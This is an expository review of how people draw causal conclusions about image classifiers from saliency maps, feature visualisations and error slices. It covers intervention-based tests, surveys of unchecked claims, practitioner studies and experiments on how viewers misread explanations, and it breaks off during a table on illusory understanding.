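# Testing what people come to believe about a model's behaviour from saliency maps and other visual explanations

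## What a causal belief about a model claims

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "boat", "horse" or "aeroplane". Scores often run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better match. To build a classifier, engineers gather a large set of labelled photographs, the training data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores mostly agree with the labels. No one writes the rules that turn pixels into scores, so the people who built the finished program, the model, may be unable to say why one photograph scores 0.9 for "boat" and another 0.4, even when the model is very accurate.

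Researchers have tried to close that gap with various kinds of pictures. People who look at them often form a causal belief, which is a claim that some feature of the input, the model or the training data makes the model behave as it does. One such belief, "It predicts boat because of the water", is ambiguous. The speaker might mean one photograph or all of them, or might be predicting mistakes on photographs nobody has taken yet, and each reading needs its own test.

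### The pictures people look at

A saliency map is a heat map over an input that marks the parts a method scores as important for the model's output. Researchers call methods that assign such scores feature attribution methods. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call these maps a cornerstone of visual explanation and say researchers still disagree on what they are for.

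One early recipe uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, run a photograph through a deep network (a model made of many layers of simple computing units) and pick the score for one label. For every pixel they compute the derivative of that score, meaning how fast the score would move if the pixel's value changed by a tiny amount. They drop the sign, keep the largest value among the pixel's colour channels, and draw the result as brightness:

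$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here $S$ is the score, $I$ the image, $i$ and $j$ the pixel's row and column, and $c$ the colour channel. The justification is that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model is its importance, and a network behaves roughly like a linear model close to any one photograph. A hot pixel is therefore one where a tiny change would move the score. Removing all the water from a photograph is a very large change, so the derivative may not predict its effect.

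Masking methods make larger changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) already describes an occlusion test that covers portions of an image and records the classifier's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover them at random:

1. Draw a coarse grid and switch each cell on or off by chance. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, with soft edges, and shift it a little.
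2. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that the switched-off areas go dark, and run the classifier on the result.
3. Do this with many masks and record the score each time.
4. Average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score, and divide by the average mask value.

Apart from the soft edges, a pixel's heat is then the mean prediction over the copies that include it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets the formula the same way. The heat is easy to misread because a pixel with no influence gets the average score of all the masked copies, not zero. It therefore does not measure how far the score would drop without that pixel.

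A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate one unit of a network. The procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly computes and makes small pixel changes that raise the unit's activation. On its own, this produces a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints such as blurring or jittering the image between steps. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that only accompany them. But its own example shows that a single image can mislead. A visualisation with two eyes and downward curves suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimiser had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which made fur texture the better guess. Photographs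 from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

People also look directly at a model's mistakes. Visual analytics tools are interactive displays of a model's data, errors or internals, and many show grids of photographs that the model got wrong. Some sort the errors into slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) study how people look at 20 images from a slice and write down what the failing group seems to be, such as stop signs in snowy places. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) warn that users' causal explanations of a model's performance may be impossible to verify without collecting more data.

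### Four beliefs from one picture

Suppose the heat in a saliency map lies on the water below a boat. A viewer could take away any of these:

| Belief | As someone might put it | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| This region changed this output | "The water raised the boat score of this photograph" | Change the water in that photograph and run the model again |
| The model depends on this feature in general | "Water raises boat scores" | Change the water in many photographs and average the results |
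| The model fails on this group because of this feature | "It misses boats on land because there is no water" | Measure accuracy on boats on land, then vary the water to see whether it is the reason |
| The training data made it so | "It learned this because nearly all the training boats were afloat" | Change the training photographs and train again |

The example comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics from small patches of the image. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of about 10,000 photographs. Their average precision on boats, a standard measure of accuracy, was fairly close, at 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's heat maps highlighted the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted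 the water underneath. Bach and colleagues therefore predicted that the Fisher vector classifier's performance was "likely to decrease drastically" on boats out of the water, but they did not test this. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made the prediction more strongly, arguing that classifiers like this one "will certainly fail" in the real world, where a sailing boat may sit on a trailer.

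Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested a boat on land in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, giving both classifiers a photograph of a stranded shipwreck. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the network's map still showed evidence for "boat" along the wreck's outline. The result fits the forecast, but it comes from one photograph, and a wreck differs from a boat on a trailer even though both are out of the water.

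The horse photographs in the same collection are a clearer example, because the researchers edited the images. The heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected one. The tag therefore affected the classifier's output on both images. The broader claim that the classifier recognises horses by the tag can only be partly right, since about 20% of the horse photographs carried a tag. On many of the others, the heatmap highlighted the hurdles of a show-jumping course.

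Even a belief about a single output must specify which output it is about. Elisha and colleagues point out that viewers may take the same map as an answer to "Why husky?" or to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture could matter for distinguishing a husky from a shih-tzu but hardly at all for whether the animal is a dog. In the boat example, removing the water might lower both the "boat" and "aeroplane" scores without changing the model's answer.

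A causal belief about a failing group has two parts. The first is that the model underperforms on the group, which Johnson and colleagues define as an accuracy gap above a threshold, for instance 20 percentage points. The gap is the model's accuracy on all photographs of a class, such as stop signs, minus its accuracy on those that match a description, such as stop signs in snow. In their illustration, accuracy is 70% overall and 33% on the group, a gap of 37 points. The second part is that the described feature, here snow, causes the failures. The gap can't show this, because snowy photographs may also be dim, and a model that fails in dim light would produce the same numbers.

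Beliefs about training are the furthest from what the picture shows. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. Their map put the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep, and they suggested that black sheep might be scarce in the training data. That is a reasonable guess, but the map comes from a finished model and one photograph, and it could look the same even if black sheep were plentiful in the training data. Counting them would show whether they were scarce. Testing whether scarcity caused the mistake would require adding black sheep and training the network again.

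### The effect of a feature

The belief that a model depends on a feature has an exact form. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept as the average output when someone sets the concept to present, minus the average output when someone sets it to absent:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

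Here $f(I)$ is the model's score for image $I$, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The symbol $do$ stands for an intervention, which means setting one factor to a chosen value while holding the others fixed, and observing the output. Without the $do$, the formula compares photographs that happen to contain the concept with those that don't, which can give a very different value.

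An invented classifier shows how large. Its "boat" score depends only on whether the photograph contains a boat and whether it contains water:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No boat | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, half show boats. Water appears in 90% of the boat photographs and 10% of the others. Of the 500 photographs with water, 450 show a boat, and the average score is (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.4) / 500 = 0.85. Of the 500 without water, 50 show a boat, and the average score is (50 × 0.5 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.14. Photographs with water score 0.71 higher on average.

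Adding water to a photograph of a boat on land raises its score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Adding it to a photograph with neither a boat nor water raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. Half the photographs show boats, so the average effect of this intervention is 0.35, about half of what the comparison suggested. The rest of the difference is due to the boat, which is a confounder, a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Boats raise the score themselves, and they are usually photographed on water.

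The gap can be wide even when water has no effect on the classifier's score. A second classifier might ignore water and give 0.9 to every photograph with a boat and 0.1 to every other photograph. On the same 1,000 photographs, its scores average 0.82 for those with water and 0.18 for those without. The gap is 0.64, close to the first classifier's 0.71, but adding or removing water would not change any of the second classifier's scores.

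Goyal and colleagues produced this situation with a real network. They trained it to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Then they flipped the colour of each test bar without changing its position or width. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer either way, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that scores how much a human-named concept matters to a class, gave colour 1.0, the highest possible score. The experiment also bears on training beliefs. Colour and label were strongly correlated in the training images, but the network still learned to ignore colour, so a skew in the training data does not show that the model learned it.

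The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others, but Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a boat on a trailer has a road under it, so adding water would also mean changing the road. The average effect also depends on the set of photographs. If 90% of them showed boats, the effect of water on the first classifier would be 0.39.

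Several researchers sort such questions on a three-rung ladder introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (do water and high scores go together?), the middle one is intervention (does adding water raise scores?), and the top one is the counterfactual (would this photograph have scored lower without its water?). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which is about language models, argues that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) puts saliency maps on the bottom rung because they locate what was relevant without explaining why. That seems too low for masking methods, which do intervene, though only by darkening patches of one photograph. The same paper places LIME,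 another method that alters the input and records the result, higher up.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that compelling saliency maps can be only weakly tied to a model's computation. It also separates causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a feature affects the output without showing how. In the invented example, water is relevant, but its average effect of 0.35 doesn't show whether water counts as evidence for a boat in itself or makes the hull easier to pick out. The table hints at some of both, since water adds 0.3 without a boat and 0.4 with one.

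The effect of water on the score also doesn't show whether the first classifier fails on boats out of the water, because that depends on the cut-off, the score at which the program answers "boat". With a cut-off of 0.45, it finds every boat on land, rejects every empty lake and makes no mistakes, even though water changes its score a lot. With a cut-off of 0.6, it misses every boat on land. A saliency map of the score would look the same in both cases.

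## How often such claims are checked: surveys of papers and studies of practitioners

Checking a causal belief takes extra work, such as editing photographs or retraining a model, and researchers can publish a picture with an interpretation without doing it. Two surveys of papers from before 2023 counted how often authors made such checks. One of the surveys is about programs that play video games.

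### Claims about game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers on agents that learn to play games by deep reinforcement learning. Such an agent is a deep network that takes in the screen and picks a move, and it is trained to collect more reward, such as points.

The survey started from papers that cite the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. Out of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and those 11 contained 46 claims:

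| Kind of map | Where the heat comes from | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | The derivative of the output with respect to each pixel | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | The change in output after blurring a small region | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | The change in estimated reward after masking an object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | The weight the network itself puts on parts of the screen | 9 | 8 | 0 |
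| Total | | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 cases, the researchers took the area highlighted in the saliency map to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of them, they also explained the agent's behaviour, and they had more direct evidence for three of these explanations.

The three checks come from two papers. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised where things were. They added a pellet right beside a path it had taken in training, and the agent repeated its old moves without collecting the pellet. In Space Invaders, where their agent mostly shot from the left edge, they turned the enemy formation upside down, and the agent kept to its routine and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018) inferred that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play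 several more games and saw that it mostly died of suffocation. This confirms the weakness but not its cause, because they changed nothing in the game.

Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) thought that an agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, was relying on the score displayed on the screen. They suggested testing this by training an agent that could not see those pixels, but Atrey and colleagues list no experiment for the claim.

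Other claims are hard to test even in principle. Zahavy and colleagues also wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, who was then "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could falsify a "misunderstanding". The agent may have confused the diver with an enemy, or it may fire at anything that moves, and the same map would be consistent with either explanation. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) wrote that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has only 13 cars left to overtake, because the heat moves from the cars to the counter. Changing the counter and seeing whether the driving changes would test whether the agent uses it, but it is hard to think of a result that would show the agent was not celebrating.

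Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims based on saliency maps state which concept is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. In Breakout, for example, one such claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a half-finished tunnel through them, and that it therefore steers the ball towards the tunnel. An experimenter can test this claim by moving the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form in altered versions of two games, and the results cast doubt on all three. But they had picked those claims for being atypical, interesting or popular, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the 46 claims in the survey are wrong.

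Of the 46 claims in the survey, 17 came from one paper by Yang and colleagues, which tested none of them. Even without that paper, only three of the remaining 29 claims were tested in an experiment. The counts describe the field in 2019, when it was young, and there does not seem to be a later count of the same kind.

### Insights in visual analytics papers

Subramonyam and Hullman collected 414 papers on visual analytics tools, published from 2010 to 2022, and kept the 76 that presented an interactive visualisation, explained how a person could use it to change something about a model, stated design goals and included some evaluation. They divided a sample of 52 between them and spent two to three hours on each paper. One would expect these papers to report measured improvements, since their authors had said the tool could change a model.

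All 52 papers contain a case study, in which the authors or an expert work through a dataset with the tool and report what they notice. In one, an analyst made a small intervention on the model by setting the pixels of a water surface to zero to learn how much they contributed to the label "boat house". More commonly, the evidence for an insight was that an expert had reached it. Authors quoted experts thinking aloud or pointed out that an observation agreed with earlier work. They tested whether an insight held up, for instance on other inputs or another model, in only a couple of papers.

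In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on an insight by changing the data, the model or the training. An expert did so in 15 of these, and in the other 12 only the authors did, in examples they had designed. Nineteen of the 52 papers reported how an action affected the model, mostly as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 contained no concrete evidence of an effect. Eight papers measured how well people performed with the tool.

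Even the 19 are weaker evidence about causes than they look. In one paper, an expert added batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between a network's layers), retrained the network and lowered its error by 9%. The change was worth making, but the result doesn't show that the expert was right about what had been wrong, because batch normalisation helps many networks. Someone can also diagnose a problem correctly and then choose a fix that does nothing.

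Subramonyam and Hullman distinguish claims about the model at hand from claims about how a kind of model behaves in general. A user can often check a claim about the model at hand, for example by removing part of the data or changing a training setting and seeing whether the output changes on a given set of test examples. A claim that a whole class of models learns in a certain way or has a certain blind spot needs tests under new conditions. In the boat example, someone with the Fisher vector classifier could mask the water in the existing photographs and record the classifier's scores. To support the claim that such classifiers generally rely on backgrounds, they would need to test other classifiers of that type on other classes and probably other photographs.

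Only a few authors in the sample admitted that they could not test users' explanations without new data. One paper reported that some expert users disapproved of extracting rules from a finished model to explain its decisions, because the rules might fit only the data at hand.

The counts in the two surveys show that, in these two areas, readers usually had to take the explanation on trust. They don't show how many of the unchecked claims are false, because an untested explanation may be correct, and authors may have run checks that they left out of the paper.

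### How practitioners check their hypotheses

Researchers have also observed and interviewed people who build models professionally. *What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes how data scientists form beliefs about what a model has learned. Its framework has four steps: collect inputs and outputs, group them into patterns, form hypotheses and assess them. The last step can be weak in practice. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) follows the same steps with a tool that groups images by which models agree on them. Users assess a hypothesis by looking at the attributes of the images in a group, which cannot show what causes the failures.

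For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven people who develop vision models at a technology company. These developers look at one bad result or a group of them and form a plausible hypothesis about the cause, but they seldom validate it. More often they go straight to changing the model, the data or the performance measure, and keep the change if the results improve enough. That improvement is the same kind of evidence as in the 19 papers and has the same weakness.

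The interviews suggest that the effort involved is a large part of the reason. One engineer was studying burgers on which a food detector did badly. All the photographs had other foods in the background, such as bread and fries, and it remained unclear which of these, if any, caused the problem. Nobody had labelled the photographs for these foods, so finding comparable ones meant searching by hand. Another engineer described spending one to two hours picking out images and keeping a file of the ones with particular facial features. People typically made this effort when they had to justify a large request to the teams that collect and annotate data.

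Yuan and colleagues built their tool to make such checks easier. An engineer can type a description, such as "people wearing hats", retrieve matching images and compare the model's performance on them with its performance on other images. This tests whether the failure extends beyond a handful of examples, and further searches can rule out some rival explanations. But as with the stop signs in snow, a gap in performance would not show that hats are the cause.

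Other studies describe practitioners working with little fixed procedure. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, found that people looking for bugs in vision models combined visual and textual explanations in no standard order, and called for interfaces that guide them. Their later study of how practitioners handle failures before deployment, *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), recommended specialised training. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners and found that they formed assumptions independently of one another and recorded them vaguely, which may make those assumptions hard for colleagues to test.

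Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, instead watched 11 data scientists work on a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each had plots from either a model built to be readable, with a curve for every feature, or SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38.

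Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant saw the jump and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data and concluded that all was good because the result for age matched SHAP's. But both the test and the plot reflected the false ages in the data. To expose the error, the participant needed evidence from outside that dataset, or at least a reason to ask why so many high earners were exactly 38.

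Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about it, and they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. One respondent who saw a rearranged plot explained why marriage, a college education and being white indicated a high income, and added that this "makes actual sense".

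*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, June 2026) found that experience changes how people check their conclusions. The study gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP plots of a model trained on the Titanic's passenger list. Experts tended to begin with a hypothesis about the data and often wrote their own code to confirm it, sometimes ignoring SHAP. Novices treated the plots as the truth about the model. One recalled from an earlier plot that men were more likely to survive, and felt that a single prediction "seems to align with what I saw earlier". Another read the plots as showing that women were more likely to survive, which is what happened.

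The experts' caution also led to mistakes. Several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart. Novices scored slightly higher on questions about the data and the model (81% correct against 74%), which Naqvi and colleagues attribute to the novices' closer reading of the plots. The "experts" were also young, as all 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers separated them from the novices mainly by a test of AI knowledge.

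Both SHAP studies used tables of data, so they are only indirect evidence about heat maps on photographs. A copyright tag in a photograph is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a spike at age 38. But computing the average income of 38-year-olds from a table is easier than finding boats on land in a folder of unlabelled photographs.

### Whether exploration needs proof

There is a reasonable defence of unchecked insights. Much visualisation research consists of design studies, in which researchers work with experts on a real problem, build a tool for it and report what they learned. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that rigour means something different in such work and that it may be too early to expect results that replicate or generalise. On this view, a hunch from a case study is useful if it gives someone an idea worth pursuing, even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

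One to three favourable examples prove only that a tool can seem helpful at least once, but many authors claim more. They use a case study to argue that a type of display improves models, or cite earlier tools as a "great success" in interpreting deep networks. To show that a tool helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with what experts achieve without it. The examples may also be unusually favourable. Authors often chose well-known datasets and showed that their tool could reveal patterns other people had already found, and some asked the same experts to help design the tool and judge it. Few said how long they had searched for a good example.

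Subramonyam and Hullman want exploratory papers to pose questions instead of asserting answers, to report a model's performance before and after a change, and to disclose the effort behind each example. They do not ask for proof of every insight. Atrey and colleagues take much the same position on saliency maps, recommending them for finding hypotheses to test by experiment. This seems right, and it is how Lapuschkin and colleagues came to test the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

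Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about why a model behaves as it does must be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour if people are to evaluate models with them. They draw on Leavitt and Morcos (2020), who complained that heat maps and pictures of network components often build intuition without producing a falsifiable claim. Lee and colleagues think that methods which intervene on a model's internals do better, but still often fail to meet these standards. Changing one supposed feature can alter several behaviours at once, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one.

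## Experiments on how people draw causes from a picture

People seldom test the explanations they take from a picture, so how they arrive at them matters a lot. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) gives a precise account of this for saliency maps. It starts from research on how people predict one another. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's preferences tends to assume the stranger shares their own, and Yang and colleagues think people treat an image classifier the same way.

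### Comparing the map with one's own

On this account, a viewer first expects the classifier to choose the label that they would choose themselves. When a saliency map appears, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more they believe that the classifier chose it. Yang and colleagues write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

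$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $e$ the saliency map and $c$ a label. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the viewer's estimate, before seeing a map, of the probability that the classifier chose $c$. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how likely the viewer would be to give this map as their own reason for $c$. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every label under consideration, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

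The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $e^P$, the average map that people draw for that label:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P))\right], \qquad \text{sim}(e, e^P) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

The similarity is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps, divided by the overall size of each map. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge, and is the only quantity Yang and colleagues fitted to people's answers. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less alike.

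In a made-up example, a viewer is 70% sure that a classifier labelled a photograph "boat" and 30% sure it chose "aeroplane". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the viewer would draw for "boat" and 0.7 to the one they would draw for "aeroplane". If $\lambda$ is 4, their belief in "boat" drops to 32%.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels the deep network ResNet-50 had chosen for each. One label was correct. The other was the network's answer if it had been wrong, or a label it often confused with the correct one if it had been right. The researchers deliberately included many photographs that the network got wrong, so it was right on 30 and wrong on 59. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Another 137 people drew the regions needed for the theory's comparison.

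Without maps, participants guessed that the network was right in 73% of trials. The maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the network got wrong, and slightly lowered it on those it got right. The effect varied a lot between photographs, and people guessed worse with the map than without it on 33 of the 89.

For each photograph, the researchers compared the share of people who guessed the network's answer with the share that the theory predicted. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the photographs identically. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The correlation also overstates how well the theory explains the effect of the maps, since some of the agreement comes from the prior, which the researchers measured by asking the group without maps about the same photographs. A planned analysis tested the comparison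 step better by setting the full theory against the prior alone, and the full theory predicted people's answers more accurately. It also did better than versions with a cruder measure of similarity or a differently shaped curve.

The evidence that people project their own reasoning onto the network is less direct. The 73% is consistent with that idea, but participants may instead have heard that image classifiers are accurate. Both assumptions lead to the same guess on photographs that people find easy. The drawings are also an imperfect measure of people's reasons, because participants were asked only to enclose the object for the correct label, while for the other label they enclosed the regions they believed "the robot attended to".

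If the theory is roughly right, a map that matches a viewer's expectation will persuade them whether or not it is accurate, because nothing in the formula depends on how the classifier works. Suppose the map highlights the hull of a boat, as the viewer expected. They become more confident that the classifier answered "boat", and probably also that it did so because of the hull, though the experiment only asked about labels. The classifier may in fact have relied on the water, and the match may be an accident of the method that drew the map. A map can also match two labels equally well. Someone who would mark the whole dog for both "husky" and "shih-tzu" can't tell from a map that covers the whole dog which of the two the classifier chose.

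A mismatch is also ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, lists three possible explanations: the network uses unsuitable parts of the image, the map misrepresents what the network uses, or people are wrong about which parts matter. The paper describes a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that suggests the third is realistic. People ranked 50 segments of a scene by how relevant each was to classifying it, putting the main object first and neglecting its surroundings. Other people then saw the segments one at a time, and needed fewer to recognise the scene when the order came from a network's ranking than when it came from the human one. A viewer who distrusts a map for highlighting the background may therefore be underestimating how much the background helps even people recognise a scene.

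### Seeing more or less importance than the map displays

Yang and colleagues assume that viewers read the heat map correctly. *See What I Mean?* (2025), a later account of how people understand explanations, treats reading the colours as a separate step. In its example, the viewer notices the most prominent red region but needs to know how heat maps work to interpret what the red means for the model.

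Experiments on text show that this step can go wrong. For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in a randomly chosen strength of red. The workers believed that the shading showed how much each word mattered to a program that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how important it had been "to the model". Because the shades were random, any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader.

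Colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings, so they mostly read the map. But among words of the same shade, ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured box around it. Ratings were lower in long sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. They also depended on the colours of the other words, which suggests that people judged each shade relative to its neighbours.

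People also gave higher ratings to emotionally strong words. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly answered an easier question, which was how important the word would be to themselves. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason why it should matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This looks much like the projection that Yang and colleagues describe. The statistical support is weak, though, because the effect of emotional words did not reappear when the researchers replaced the random shades with scores from a real attribution method.

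The effect of word length did reappear in that follow-up and in a German version of the experiment about fact-checking. Showing importance as bars above the words removed this effect, and adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the drift over time. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions, and the adjusted colours introduced a new error related to word length.

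In a further experiment with sentences from Wikipedia, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, confirmed the effect of word length and found that the shade of an adjacent word matters too. When the shades were random, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured word outside the phrase made it seem less important. When the shades came from SHAP scores, the pattern differed, and the words to the right within a phrase had the clearer influence. The details may not carry over to photographs, which people don't read from left to right. But people also group parts of a photograph together, such as a hull and its sail, so strong colour on one part could plausibly make the other seem more important.

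### Reading intentions into highlighted evidence

One worker in Schuff and colleagues' experiment gave a faintly coloured surname the lowest rating and commented, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". People often describe programs this way, and psychologists have studied the habit since at least 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what social science can teach AI researchers, calls this social attribution. The term concerns how people explain behaviour, and their explanations may have little to do with the real causes.

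Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, apply this to programs that highlight words in a text. In these programs, a selector picks out some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had considered the highlights a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers infer more from the highlights than which words the predictor saw. A reader may see them as a summary, as if the program had condensed the text before choosing an answer, or as evidence, as if it had chosen an answer and then looked for words to support it.

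Both readings can be wrong. In an invented example, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The program wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". A reader would conclude that the program gave too much weight to that word. But the selector may have chosen "negative" because of the word "Iran", which went with bad reviews in its training data, and then passed along "disappointed" because it had been trained to pick the words that people would pick. In that case, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer, even though "Iran" was not highlighted.

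The selector could also pass on its decision through the pattern of the highlights, for example by marking the start of a text for one answer and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this could happen in real programs by training a separate network to predict a program's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time with one program, where chance was 50%. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used it.

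They propose changing the program to fit what readers assume. The predictor first answers from the whole text, the selector then picks words to highlight, and a final check confirms that those words alone produce the same answer. The highlighted words can then count as evidence for the answer, though other words may also have mattered.

The distinction between summary and evidence also applies to a heat map that highlights the water in a photograph classified as "boat". A viewer who reads the map as a summary will think that the rest of the photograph hardly mattered and that the classifier would label the water alone "boat", while a viewer who reads it as evidence will think only that the water helped. Cropping the photograph to the water could refute the first belief without refuting the second.

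### Feeling that one understands

People also tend to think they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and then to explain how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who had seen explanations of a model's predictions. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red and blue shading, computed with SHAP, showed how much each entry raised or lowered that prediction. Participants could also call up more requests or make up their own and see what the model predicted. Forty people took part over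 a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone.

After exploring the table, participants wrote down how they thought the model worked. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict for new requests and finally saw how they had done. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
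|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

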